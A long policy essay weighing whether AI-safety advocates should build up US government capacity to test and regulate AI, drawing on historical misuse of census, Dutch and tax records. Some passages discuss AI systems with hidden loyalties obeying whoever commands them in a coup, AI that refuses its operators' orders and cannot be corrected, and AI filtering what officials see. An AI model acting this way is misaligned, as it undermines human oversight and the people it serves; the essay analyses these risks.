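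A government can safely wait only if the warning it gets is longer than the time it needs to build. If a laboratory takes three years to build and the warning is one year, a government that waits will face the danger for two years without the laboratory. This is a reason to start early on things that are slow to build, such as a staff of experienced testers. There is less reason to hurry over a reporting rule that needs five emails, although Congress is also slow, and Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If transformative AI arrived in two years, the laboratory would be late even if work began today, so the argument is strongest for people who expect transformative AI towards the middle or end of the decade.

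### Who would oversee the overseers

Libertarians object that regulators who are given more capacity will look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock admit that they cannot rule this out. They answer that elected politicians (in the United States, Congress and the White House) should supervise the agencies, and that reporting duties, evaluations and better hiring are hard to abuse. Bullock adds that companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands regulation. Some apparently adopted this view in June. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), parts of an industry that had counted on Trump's hands-off approach wanted rules like Biden's.

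Supervision by politicians is a fair answer to the fear of an overzealous agency, since a president who dislikes regulation can restrain it. But it does not address the fear that the president will use the agency to stay in power or punish enemies. Winter and Bullock treat that as a separate objection and accept that it should seriously limit what powers governments get. They leave emergency powers off their list and suggest a law barring officials from using AI systems that fail tests of whether they refuse illegal orders. They also argue that many kinds of capacity help a government protect its citizens without equally helping it to threaten them.

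However, they give agencies discretion over definitions and count on White House oversight to keep those agencies accountable. An advocate who fears the White House should give this safeguard no weight. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Later the same month, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, long a bipartisan regulator of technology companies, at will. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that this makes it much harder to build an expert staff at a distance from politics.

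Congress is a better check, because its members are elected separately from the president and control federal spending. But it needs a majority willing to confront the president, and it needs to know what the executive is doing. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. In October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not establish which models it covered. Congress can demand such documents, hold hearings and withhold funds without needing the president to sign a new regulatory law, but these tools work slowly and mostly after the executive has acted.

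The other parts of the reply also have gaps. Leaving emergency powers off a list of proposals does not remove those already in law. The Commerce Department cited a 2018 export control law as authority for its order to Anthropic, and a more expert staff could make such laws easier to use. A ban on AI systems that obey illegal orders would not prevent a race to build more powerful AI, because such a race is legal, and the executive would have to enforce the ban against itself. The remaining claim is that some capacities protect more than they threaten. Winter and Bullock think it quite unlikely that skill at safety evaluations would contribute to bad outcomes, but they offer this as a judgement and cite no cases. If they are wrong about which capacities are safe, their proposal has little other support.

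### A government that cannot use AI

Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, applied similar reasoning to the government's own use of AI in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025). Vaintrob feared that federal agencies would fall too far behind companies to supervise them. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs grew from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job postings but stayed at around 0.25% in the public sector. The agencies that did use AI were mostly military. The Defense Department accounted for 82% of the $675 million that the federal government had committed to AI contracts by August 2023.

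This gap could lead to two bad outcomes. In one, federal capacity collapses and companies effectively regulate themselves, because nobody in government can check their claims about their models. In the other, the government adopts AI late and in a rush. For example, a foreign power might break into government computers and embarrass the administration, which would then demand modernisation at once. Agencies would skip testing, have few staff who could judge what they were buying, and perhaps have only one or two suppliers to choose from. Vaintrob concluded that adopting AI gradually, starting early, would be much safer.

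The state of the government's records is part of the difficulty. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, wanted an AI tool to help it navigate the main portal of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. The magazine *Wired* reported that staff would first have had to map and label every database by hand, which would have taken several years. An administration in a hurry could not easily shorten that work, but it could skip it and accept a tool that gave wrong answers.

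Like Winter and Bullock, Vaintrob assumed that the government would act eventually and asked only how well it would do so. Vaintrob was more pessimistic about whether it would prepare in time, and so recommended building substitutes elsewhere, including independent auditors, AI institutes in countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, and teams of outside experts whom agencies could borrow in a crisis. These substitutes should appeal to advocates who distrust the people in office, because the present government does not control them and a future one could use them. Vaintrob listed several dangers of government adoption of AI, including that whoever controls the systems could use them to subvert democracy. But Vaintrob set aside the possibility that divides safety advocates, namely that well-run automation would help a government carry out harmful decisions.

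### Willingness or competence

One reader replied to Vaintrob that "government willingness", rather than competence, was holding back good AI regulation. The reader considered SB 1047 competently written, but California's governor vetoed it. The reader argued that AI companies will oppose rules that cost them money, however well drafted, while most of the public already supports regulation. Advocates should therefore work on getting politicians to do what voters want, in this reader's view. The reader also suspected that capacity could reduce willingness, because agencies that depend on AI products might hesitate to restrict them and engineers tend to be less keen on regulation than the general public.

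Vaintrob answered that good policy needs a government that is both competent and willing, that the government was not on course to become competent, and that nobody could be sure how willing it would be later. Another reader thought competence and willingness were linked, because a common argument against regulating AI is that the government botches what it regulates. The critic accepted this but thought improving competence was a very roundabout way to win support, since the government would take years to improve and the public would take longer to notice.

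In a simple model, the disagreement depends on how likely a crisis is to make the government willing to act. Suppose that good policy requires a government to be both willing and competent, and that the two are independent. If the chance of willingness is 0.1 and the chance of competence is 0.5, the chance of good policy is 0.05. Adding 0.2 to competence raises it to 0.07, while adding 0.2 to willingness raises it to 0.15, so the critic is right to work on willingness. Now suppose a crisis lifts willingness to 0.8. The chance of good policy is then 0.4, and adding 0.2 to competence raises it to 0.56, while adding 0.2 to willingness raises it to 0.5. If such a crisis has an even chance of happening, the extra competence raises the chance of good policy by 0.09 on average, nearly as much as the 0.10 from extra willingness.

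The answer depends on how suddenly a government's willingness to act can change. In ordinary times, the American record supports the critic. Winter and Bullock observe that nobody publicly opposes more investment in testing AI models, yet Congress has treated bills to set up a federal testing regime as gestures. BIS's proposed reporting rule died because a new president did not want it. But June 2026 is evidence for Vaintrob. Within about a day, officials who had rejected regulation became willing to ban two models, which left no time to hire testers.

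Researchers could also test whether expertise changes what officials want by following agencies before and after they hire technical staff, to see whether they recommend more restrictions or fewer. Britain offers a rough comparison because its AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISSI. If expertise makes officials more willing to regulate, Britain should adopt binding rules sooner than countries with similar politics and fewer experts. If Britain still does not act, the critic's case becomes stronger.

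Neither side of this exchange allowed for officials who are willing to do the wrong thing, and competence helps them too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government wants to restrain dangerous AI and a 30% chance that it wants to race ahead. If greater competence raises its chance of carrying out either policy by 20 percentage points, the chance of effective restraint rises by 2 points and the chance of an effective race rises by 6.

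## The argument for holding capacity back

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously conclude that advocates should not strengthen a state whose future rulers they cannot choose. They give four main reasons. A hostile government may inherit powers that its predecessors created for safety, interest groups may shape safety laws to serve themselves, a competent state may join the race to build AI, and rulers who have AI may no longer need other people's cooperation. The first two are mostly objections to legal authority and discretion. The last two concern capacity itself, though they have less to do with the kind of capacity CAISI has.

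### Inheriting a control point

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a version of the inheritance argument in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026). Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without a human decision. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with every other defence contractor. Patel thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have ended the contract, but he objects to the punishment and asks what the same officials would do with a law written specifically for AI.

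His argument has three premises. An AI regulator could withhold permission that a company needs. The terms of AI safety law, such as "catastrophic risk", are vague enough to justify a refusal that has nothing to do with safety. Eventually, someone will take office who wants to use these terms that way. That official might call a model manipulative for telling users the president's tariffs are a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

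American officials have stretched legal terms this far before. As Patel recounts, the Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and the NSA used it to collect the country's phone records in bulk, on the theory that some would prove relevant later. The 2018 supply chain rule was meant to keep parts made by the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware.

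Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how China turned algorithm registration into licensing. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for AI services open to the public. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model's answers fitted "core socialist values".

The Chinese case is good evidence that a control point can expand, but it involved no change of government. The United States did change government, and within hours of taking office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order requiring companies to share safety test results. Sixteen months later, Loesel notes, the White House was reportedly considering a more intrusive review of its own. An executive order is easy to revoke and replace, so refusing to create one gives little protection against a later president.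 The argument that later governments inherit these powers applies better to statutes, which are harder to repeal.

Even then, an advocate should count only the harm a new law adds. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* lists laws the government could already use, including the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers. Suppose a hostile administration has a 60% chance of forcing a company to comply under these laws and an 80% chance under a new AI statute. The statute adds 20 percentage points to the risk of forced compliance. If courts blocked the improvised uses of older laws, the 60% figure would fall and the inheritance argument would be stronger.

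A statute could also reduce the risk by limiting what officials may do. Londoño (2026) makes this case in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing AI the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs. Londoño still thinks the informal system of 2026 may be worse, because a licensing law would at least require technical grounds, public reasons and a chance to appeal. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House to get its models back on the market.

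Patel and Loesel do not ask for a less expert government either. Patel wants bans on specific destructive uses of AI, and laws against government surveillance and censorship. Loesel wants companies to keep giving models to the federal testing centre voluntarily. Londoño doubts that such testing is still voluntary, because a company that refuses may expect retaliation under some other law. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. A testing centre without legal powers can therefore gain some leverage from powers held elsewhere in government.

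When people who had long called for government oversight of AI objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, critics accused them of hypocrisy. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host and one of those accused, replied that someone can support a law letting a fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. This answers the charge of hypocrisy but not the inheritance argument, because anyone who supported the law helped give the chief that power. They should have asked beforehand who might hold the post next and whether a court could order the streets reopened.

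### How interest groups bend safety law

A government can also do harm without a would-be despot in charge. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues that politicians have little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall outside their own country and after the next election. But they benefit immediately from giving organised groups subsidies and protection. Safety advocates may therefore persuade politicians that AI matters and still see them pass laws aimed at something other than preventing catastrophe.

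Tabarrok found an example in the US Senate's May 2023 hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for local news organisations and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

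Tabarrok's main precedent is the environmental movement of the 1970s, whose success he treats as about the most that AI safety advocates could hope for. The movement won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok argues that this law now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He says that oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, that motorways have exemptions that high-speed rail lacks, and that the paperwork burdens a small clean-energy company more than it does Shell. Since many AI safety proposals would also require permits, he expects them to backfire in the same way.

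The precedent supports a narrower conclusion than Tabarrok draws. He lists the law's drawbacks without estimating the damage it prevented, so he has not shown that the country would be better off without it. His complaint also concerns legal duties and exemptions rather than overstaffing, and more staff might have finished the reviews sooner.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an earlier essay, describes a related danger through invented stories. In one, an employee must get a federal AI safety agency to approve a model's risk assessment before launch. According to the essay, such rules are likely to be misdirected and to take effort away from safety work that would have helped. This danger depends partly on capacity, but more expertise should reduce it, because an agency that understands the models is less likely to ask for useless documents.

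Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong. He had told a colleague that the industry would most likely capture the regulators. But he thought having no regulation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was more dangerous. He compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but makes sense for a patient who would probably die without it. He wanted narrow duties, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project.

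Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted this reasoning. He thought the rules the most worried people wanted had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. So he no longer saw people who put the risk from AI at 10% as natural allies of people who put it above 80%.

Suppose a strict regime halves the risk from AI but adds ten percentage points of risk from misgovernment. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 80% should support the regime, because they expect the total risk to fall to 50%, while someone who puts it at 10% should oppose it, because they expect the total to rise to 15%. These two people can agree about how governments behave and still disagree about the policy. They should find it easier to agree on Kokotajlo's reporting duty, which adds much less risk of misgovernment.

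Another reader asked why companies, which care about the next quarter's profit, would do better than politicians. Tabarrok answered that markets reward owners for thinking ahead. A farmer about to retire will not exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. But the price of a farm does not include damage to the neighbours. Similarly, an AI company's shares cannot fall below zero, however many outsiders its models harm. Tabarrok accepted that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but argued that there is no reason to expect governments to improve them.

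Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, shares much of this scepticism. He has told Wiblin that he worries about regulating through bodies that AI interests have captured, and that the real danger is concentrated power rather than rogue AI. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after new models that reason step by step impressed him. So someone can accept much of the distortion argument and still judge laws one at a time.

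### A government that joins the race

The acceleration argument, which is more directly about capacity, is that advocates who make the state more competent may hasten the government AGI project they fear. It depends on three assumptions: that governments will come to see AGI as a source of military power, that the ability to understand AI also helps a state to build it, and that a race between states would be more dangerous than the existing race between companies.

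In his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, and compared this to developing the atomic bomb by letting Uber improvise. Patel, who quotes the memo, agrees that private companies are poor guardians of the technology but sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would be better. He also thinks AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, because it has thousands of uses and many companies can supply it. He would change his mind if one organisation gained a lead that let it dominate the world, because he would not want that organisation to be a private company.

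A March 2025 forum essay, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, finds large advantages and large dangers in government control. It would mean fewer AGI projects, and so fewer chances for a project to lose control of its system or for an owner to use one to attack others. Governments also tend to be more patient than companies. But government control would concentrate power in a few people's hands, and countries with a history of distrust and war might hurry more than companies do. The essay does not conclude which effect is larger.

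The trade-off depends on how much more recklessly governments would behave. Suppose ten companies each build AGI, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 40%. If two governments replace them and each runs a 15% risk because it is rushing, the total falls to 28%. If each runs a 25% risk, the total rises to 44%. The break-even point is about 23% per government, so in this example government control increases the total risk only if each government project is more than about 4.5 times as dangerous as a company's. The calculation leaves out what the winning government might do with its AGI.

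The essay's historical comparisons give some hope that rivals could cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons, but both wanted to keep other countries from getting them. According to the essay, governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, somewhat slowed the spread of missile technology, and failed to control cryptography. AI software can be copied, as cryptography can, but training the most capable models still takes large computing facilities that a government can find.

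The essay distinguishes telling governments how powerful AGI could be from telling them how dangerous it is. This is its most troubling point for a group considering CAISSI's budget, because a testing centre does both. A report that a model can break into secure computers can alarm one official and make another want to use the model. When Anthropic's Mythos model showed exceptional hacking ability in 2026, the White House reportedly considered a review that would give the NSA first access to new models, according to Loesel. This is some evidence that capability findings attract intelligence agencies as well as safety regulators.

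But the government did not need CAISSI to learn about Mythos's abilities, because Anthropic announced them. A small testing staff would also not be enough to run an AGI project. A determined president would need computing centres and model developers, and could get both from the companies by contract or compulsion. The forum essay describes an even easier beginning, in which a few officials visit each company and ask to follow its progress informally, with existing law as an implicit threat. Withholding money for testers would do little to prevent any of this. Tabarrok himself worries that governments racing to build AI may be less skilled at making it safe, a concern that supports hiring more safety researchers.

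The acceleration argument is much stronger against a large public computing facility with its own staff of model builders, because advocates would be funding the government's ability to compete in the AI race.

### Ruling without other people's help

Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to pay taxes, run the state and defend it. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or leak. Patel recalls that East German border guards did not shoot the crowds in 1989, and that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a report of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, including the army and the police. The forecast may be too early, but the argument holds as long as AI replaces enough of the people whose refusal would matter.

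Seizing power might then take far fewer people. Suppose a president planning a coup needs 20 officers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. The chance that none of them does is only 12%. If obedient AI systems reduce the number of officers needed to three, that chance rises to 73%. The AI would only need to obey whoever gave the orders, or whoever had secretly trained it to be loyal, even if it did not want power itself.

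Entrenchment could also happen slowly, without anyone planning it. Agencies would automate one task at a time because AI was cheaper or because a rival country was doing it. If AI companies eventually produced most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that rely on oil revenue. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement, and protests would put less pressure on a state that no longer needed the protesters' work.

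A shortage of people to watch camera footage limits government surveillance, but AI could quickly remove that limit. Patel estimates that the United States has 100 million security cameras. Having an AI model examine one frame from each camera every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, at 1,000 tokens (units of data) a frame and ten cents per million tokens. He assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, so the yearly cost would fall to $300 million after two years. The government would still need access to the cameras and some way to act on what it saw.

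In Mann's terms, the state would gain infrastructural and despotic power at once. Entrenchment is therefore a real argument against capacity, and legal limits alone cannot answer it. Legal limits restrain a ruler partly because some officials will refuse to break them. If the officials are AI systems that always obey, the law may no longer restrain the ruler, even if its text is unchanged.

Patel proposes giving AI systems a moral sense of their own, so that they too can refuse orders. Advocates who fear domination see a model that refuses its commander as a safeguard, but those who fear loss of control may see a machine that people cannot correct. Patel accepts that somebody must choose the model's values, and he would let companies offer different ones rather than have the government impose them.

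LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a political check instead. The US Senate confirms principal officers but not every employee, which was sensible when one bad employee could do only limited damage. An AI system might do the work of a whole bureaucracy, so LawAI argues that Congress should have a larger role when agencies deploy such systems. This check would be useful if Congress disagreed with the president, but much less useful if its majorities were loyal to the president. An agency might also avoid a vote by automating in steps too small to count as major.

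Staff at a testing centre could check whether an AI system that the army wants to buy has a hidden loyalty to its developer or to one politician, and few other bodies would have the access to do so. But if the centre answers to that politician, it may not check. The entrenchment argument is therefore a strong one against automated police, soldiers and administrators, but only a weak one against employing people who know how to test them.

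### When a competent state hides its failures

If capable governments were also better at keeping failures quiet, voters would learn of abuses too late. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, draws on Chinese history to argue that this can happen without anyone intending it. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors had palace eunuchs carry military orders to bypass a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he thought were urgent. Niu fears that AI systems that select documents and draft decisions will gain the same influence over officials.

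Niu tests one consequence on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, recorded any incident for a country in a given year. He compares each country with itself over time, using the previous year's score on a UN index of online government services and allowing for a common trend. Across 80 observations, a rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident, though the result is significant only at the 10% level.

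The estimate from a second model, a logit that Niu uses as a robustness check, is significant at the 5% level, but only narrowly. This model can use only countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which leaves six countries and 48 observations, and standard tests overstate significance with so few countries. The UN also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain fewer than 80 new measurements of it. Niu found no effect on recorded incidents per person, and he presents the analysis as a check on whether his theory is plausible.

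Even a precise estimate could not show that governments were hiding failures. Better administration might prevent failures or resolve them before journalists notice, and Niu says his data cannot distinguish these explanations from concealment. The index measures online public services rather than AI in government, and the database also covers failures by private companies, which the quality of those services has no obvious influence on.

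Niu's cases are more persuasive than his regressions. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically demanded repayments from welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. The Netherlands wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. Both countries had highly digital governments, yet the harm built up for a long time before becoming a national scandal. These cases show that a state with high capacity can still let harm go unnoticed, but Niu chose them because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often such failures happen. His remedies include records of what an AI system left out of a file and safety reviewers who do not answer to the people running the system. Both would require additional skilled staff.

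### Who holds the power instead

A weak government leaves AI companies largely to regulate themselves, as Vaintrob feared. How bad this is depends on how many companies there are. Patel expects many competitors at every level of the industry, in which case power would stay fairly dispersed. If one company pulled far ahead, its leaders would have the kind of power that advocates of restraint wanted to keep from presidents. Even Patel accepts that the government would then have to act. But it could not quickly hire the people it had earlier declined to hire.

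Other governments would also keep building. Even if American advocates held back their own state, they would have no similar influence in Beijing, and the United States might be unable to verify China's compliance with a treaty both countries had signed. This reply is sound as a case for keeping inspectors and intelligence analysts, but weaker as a case for an AGI project, because the Chinese government can use the same argument to justify its own.

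Advocates who want to hold capacity back can seldom choose where the cuts fall. The Defense Department's AI contracts are far larger than the budget of CAISI, the testing centre at NIST. A safety group that withholds its signature from a NIST funding letter may slightly weaken CAISI, but it does not weaken the Pentagon or the NSA. If CAISI then cannot examine a new model, the White House can give the job to the NSA, whose work is closer to the uses that these advocates fear.

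A group also cannot keep surveillance tools from the government by opposing civilian expertise. Patel expects that by 2028 anyone will be able to download a model good enough to monitor camera footage, whatever limits the leading companies set. A government could run it with its existing staff. To prevent that, advocates would have to win legal limits on surveillance and find people able to tell whether an agency was breaking them.

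## Which kinds of capacity can be turned to other ends

*Repurposing* is the use of staff, data or powers built for one purpose for another that their builders did not intend. Some capacities are much easier to repurpose than others, so advocates who cannot choose the next president can still choose which capacities to ask for. Four features make repurposing easier:

- Data that identify people help officials find and act against them.
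- A general power to compel or forbid can be used against a critic as well as a dangerous company.
- Secrecy makes it hard for courts, Congress and journalists to notice a change of use.
- Redirection may cost little, so that a new government needs only a memo, not new staff and equipment.

AI agencies are too new to provide much evidence about which kinds of capacity can be turned to other ends. Population records have a longer history. Governments have often collected them for harmless reasons and later used them to find people.

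### The census and Japanese Americans

In 1910 President William Howard Taft proclaimed that nobody could "be harmed in any way" by answering the census. During the First World War, officials used the answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer 2009) explains that the law then protected only businesses' answers, and that officials argued Taft's promise did not have the force of law. In 1929 Congress extended the protection to individuals.

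Ten years later, the Justice Department wanted to open individual records to the FBI and military intelligence. The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition, and the administration dropped the proposal. After the 1940 election, the administration forced Austin to retire. Within days of taking over, his successor, J.C. Capt, was working on a bill to open the records. The bill stalled in the House, but in March 1942, after Pearl Harbor, Congress passed a version as part of the Second War Powers Act. The act let the Commerce Secretary give any record in the department to any agency that requested it in writing for the conduct of the war.

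The Census Bureau had already begun helping the Army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It supplied tables showing how many lived on each city block, which was legal even before the repeal because the tables named nobody. Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", statistics for areas small enough to help officials find and target a group. The bureau also lent its expertise, and Capt told Calvert Dedrick, a senior statistician working with the Army, not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

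For decades the bureau denied that it had also released names. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reported that Anderson and Seltzer had found memos in the Commerce Department's files showing that it had. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days. The list covered 79 people, according to HeraldNet. The official reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, but the threat was 17 months old, and the man accused of making it had since entered hospital with schizophrenia. Seltzer thought the quick reply suggested an established routine, though the memos do not show that the bureau released names for any other area.

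The release came more than a year after the removals began, so the block tables and Dedrick's work probably did much more harm than the 79 names. Neither required a confidential record, so an agency that protects individual files can still help a government persecute a group.

### The Dutch population registers

In the 1930s the Netherlands built a population register that followed each resident "from cradle to grave". Its designers wanted to simplify local administration and help social researchers. Germany occupied the country in 1940. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 27% of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands survived, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France.

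The German occupiers had to add information to the Dutch population register before it identified everyone they counted as Jewish. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how much the registration of Jews contributed to their murder, describes how they did this. The cards recorded membership of a Jewish congregation, but the Nazi definition depended on the number of Jewish grandparents. J.L. Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, warned that tracing everyone's descent through older records would take years. The Germans instead ordered anyone with a Jewish grandparent to report to the local mayor. Almost everyone complied, partly because they assumed the authorities could find the information anyway. Local officials then marked Jewish residents' cards with a J and kept their addresses up to date. The occupiers used these addresses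 to summon people for deportation or take them from their homes.

Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the death toll. Johan Blom, whose work Croes reviews, considered the thorough Dutch bureaucracy decisive, especially its almost complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Croes objects that registration worked the same way throughout the country, yet 52% of Jews survived in Enschede and only 12% in Winschoten. He found that survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. His evidence shows that registration did not lead to the death of everyone on the lists. But registration could still have lowered survival in every town, so differences between towns cannot show how much it contributed to the gap with Belgium.

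According to Croes, at least 28,000 Jews went into hiding in the Netherlands, or 20% of those registered, compared with about 30,000 of the 66,000 in Belgium, or 45%. The register may have contributed to this difference, since accurate registers and good identity cards would have made hiding harder. Other historians blame the late start of organised Dutch resistance, which would also have made hiding harder.

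Tammes compared 21 countries and areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. A larger share of Jews died where the authorities had not registered them beforehand, though the difference was not statistically significant. At least 90% of Jews died in three of the four places with no registration at all, and Denmark was the exception. In much of eastern Europe, German units shot people near their homes, and local collaborators helped identify them. So a government can commit genocide without a register. But the comparison combines these shootings with killings in places where the occupiers had to find people by their addresses, so it is weak evidence about the effect of registration in those places. Tammes attributes part of the Dutch death toll to registration.

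Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, give the register a larger role. They argue that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews because many refugees avoided registration. Croes's results weaken this argument. He found that hardly anyone refused to register and that, nationally, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, although Jews of other nationalities were more likely to survive.

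The occupiers' behaviour suggests that they valued lists. In Denmark they raided the Jewish community's offices for names and addresses, but found little because its leaders had moved the papers to state archives. In Athens, Italian forces destroyed the lists when they withdrew, and the rabbi refused to make new ones. The Germans then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue, and in March 1944 they deported Jews from the city. Destroying a list can therefore delay a government, but may not stop it if it has enough force to make another.

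### Tax records and immigration enforcement

In April 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and several IRS officials resigned over the agreement. ICE requested addresses for 1.28 million people, but the IRS could verify only 47,289 of them, or about 4%, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. The number was low partly because ICE had to supply an address for the IRS to check. But for up to 5% of the people it verified, the IRS mistakenly added address details that ICE did not have.

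The courts have treated the agreement differently from the way the IRS carried it out. In November 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly temporarily blocked the sharing. In a separate case the following February, a federal appeals court refused to restrict sharing under the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. Two days later, Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the IRS had broken privacy law in handling tens of thousands of taxpayers' data, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026).

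On 8 September 2026 the same appeals court unanimously upheld her November order. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that brought a similar lawsuit, explains that the procedure let ICE obtain data without naming the responsible investigator or showing why the data were relevant, both of which the law requires. The ruling therefore does not bar sharing that follows the required steps. According to Thomson Reuters, the government argues in another appeal that the law requires the IRS to hand over addresses when it receives a valid request.

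Congress removed the legal protection for census records in 1942, but the law protecting tax records was still in force in 2025. The courts could use that law to stop the sharing, but they issued their first order seven months after the agreement, when ICE already had thousands of addresses. In both cases, redirecting the data took little work because the agencies had already collected and organised it.

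### Rating the capacities proposed for AI

Most proposals for AI governance would collect less personal information than a census or a tax agency does. They differ more in the powers they create and in how openly officials would use those powers. The ratings below are judgements based on the four features, and the details of a law could change any rating.

| Capacity | Data that identify people | Power to compel or forbid | Secrecy | Cost of redirection | Ease of misuse |
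|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Few | None if voluntary | Varies | Low for tests of hacking ability, otherwise higher | Low, except for hacking tests |
| Incident reporting | Some users and employees | Limited to demanding reports | Moderate | Moderate | Fairly low |
| Register of computing power | Mostly companies | Limited to demanding reports | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Licensing | Few | Broad | Varies | Very low | High |
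| Secret review before release | Few | Informal pressure | High | Low | High |
| Emergency powers | Varies | Very broad | Often high | Very low | Very high |

Evaluations mostly produce facts about software. Knowing that a model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen would not help a government find its critics.

Incident reports could contain more sensitive material. If a chatbot helped someone plan an attack, the company's report might include that person's conversations. A government could then gradually widen the definition of an incident to cover political speech. The federal office for whistleblowers that Winter and Bullock propose would hold the names of employees who had accused their companies, and a government friendly to one of those companies might give it the names. Agencies could reduce both dangers by collecting names only when investigators needed them.

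A register of computing power would record who owns or rents enough AI chips to train a frontier model. California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*), and very few organisations train models that large. But more efficient training could make this threshold outdated, as it did the bill's cost limit. If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up, the register would also cover smaller companies and perhaps university laboratories.

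The US government repurposed similar records during the Second World War. In May 1942 President Roosevelt issued rules for sharing the Commerce Department's records, and within 96 days the War Production Board and two other agencies had made at least 31 requests for confidential data. Anderson and Seltzer found that the business data released under the 1942 law was used mainly for war planning and procurement, and that companies generally accepted this. A government that wanted to race ahead with AI could similarly use a register of computing power to decide whose data centres to take over. But inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would need much the same register, so advocates who want a treaty can't avoid this risk entirely.

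Licensing can be turned to other ends with almost no change, because an official can refuse a licence for a bad reason through the same process as for a good one. Review before release can give officials similar power without a licensing law. Under the secret framework of Executive Order 14409, a group led by the NSA can examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy points out that about 100 organisations have early access to models and that the government has not published its criteria for choosing them. Officials could use this access to reward friendly companies without issuing an order that a court could review.

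National security does not require this much secrecy. De Mooy notes that for decades the government published the technical thresholds for export controls, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without learning how the government tested their products.

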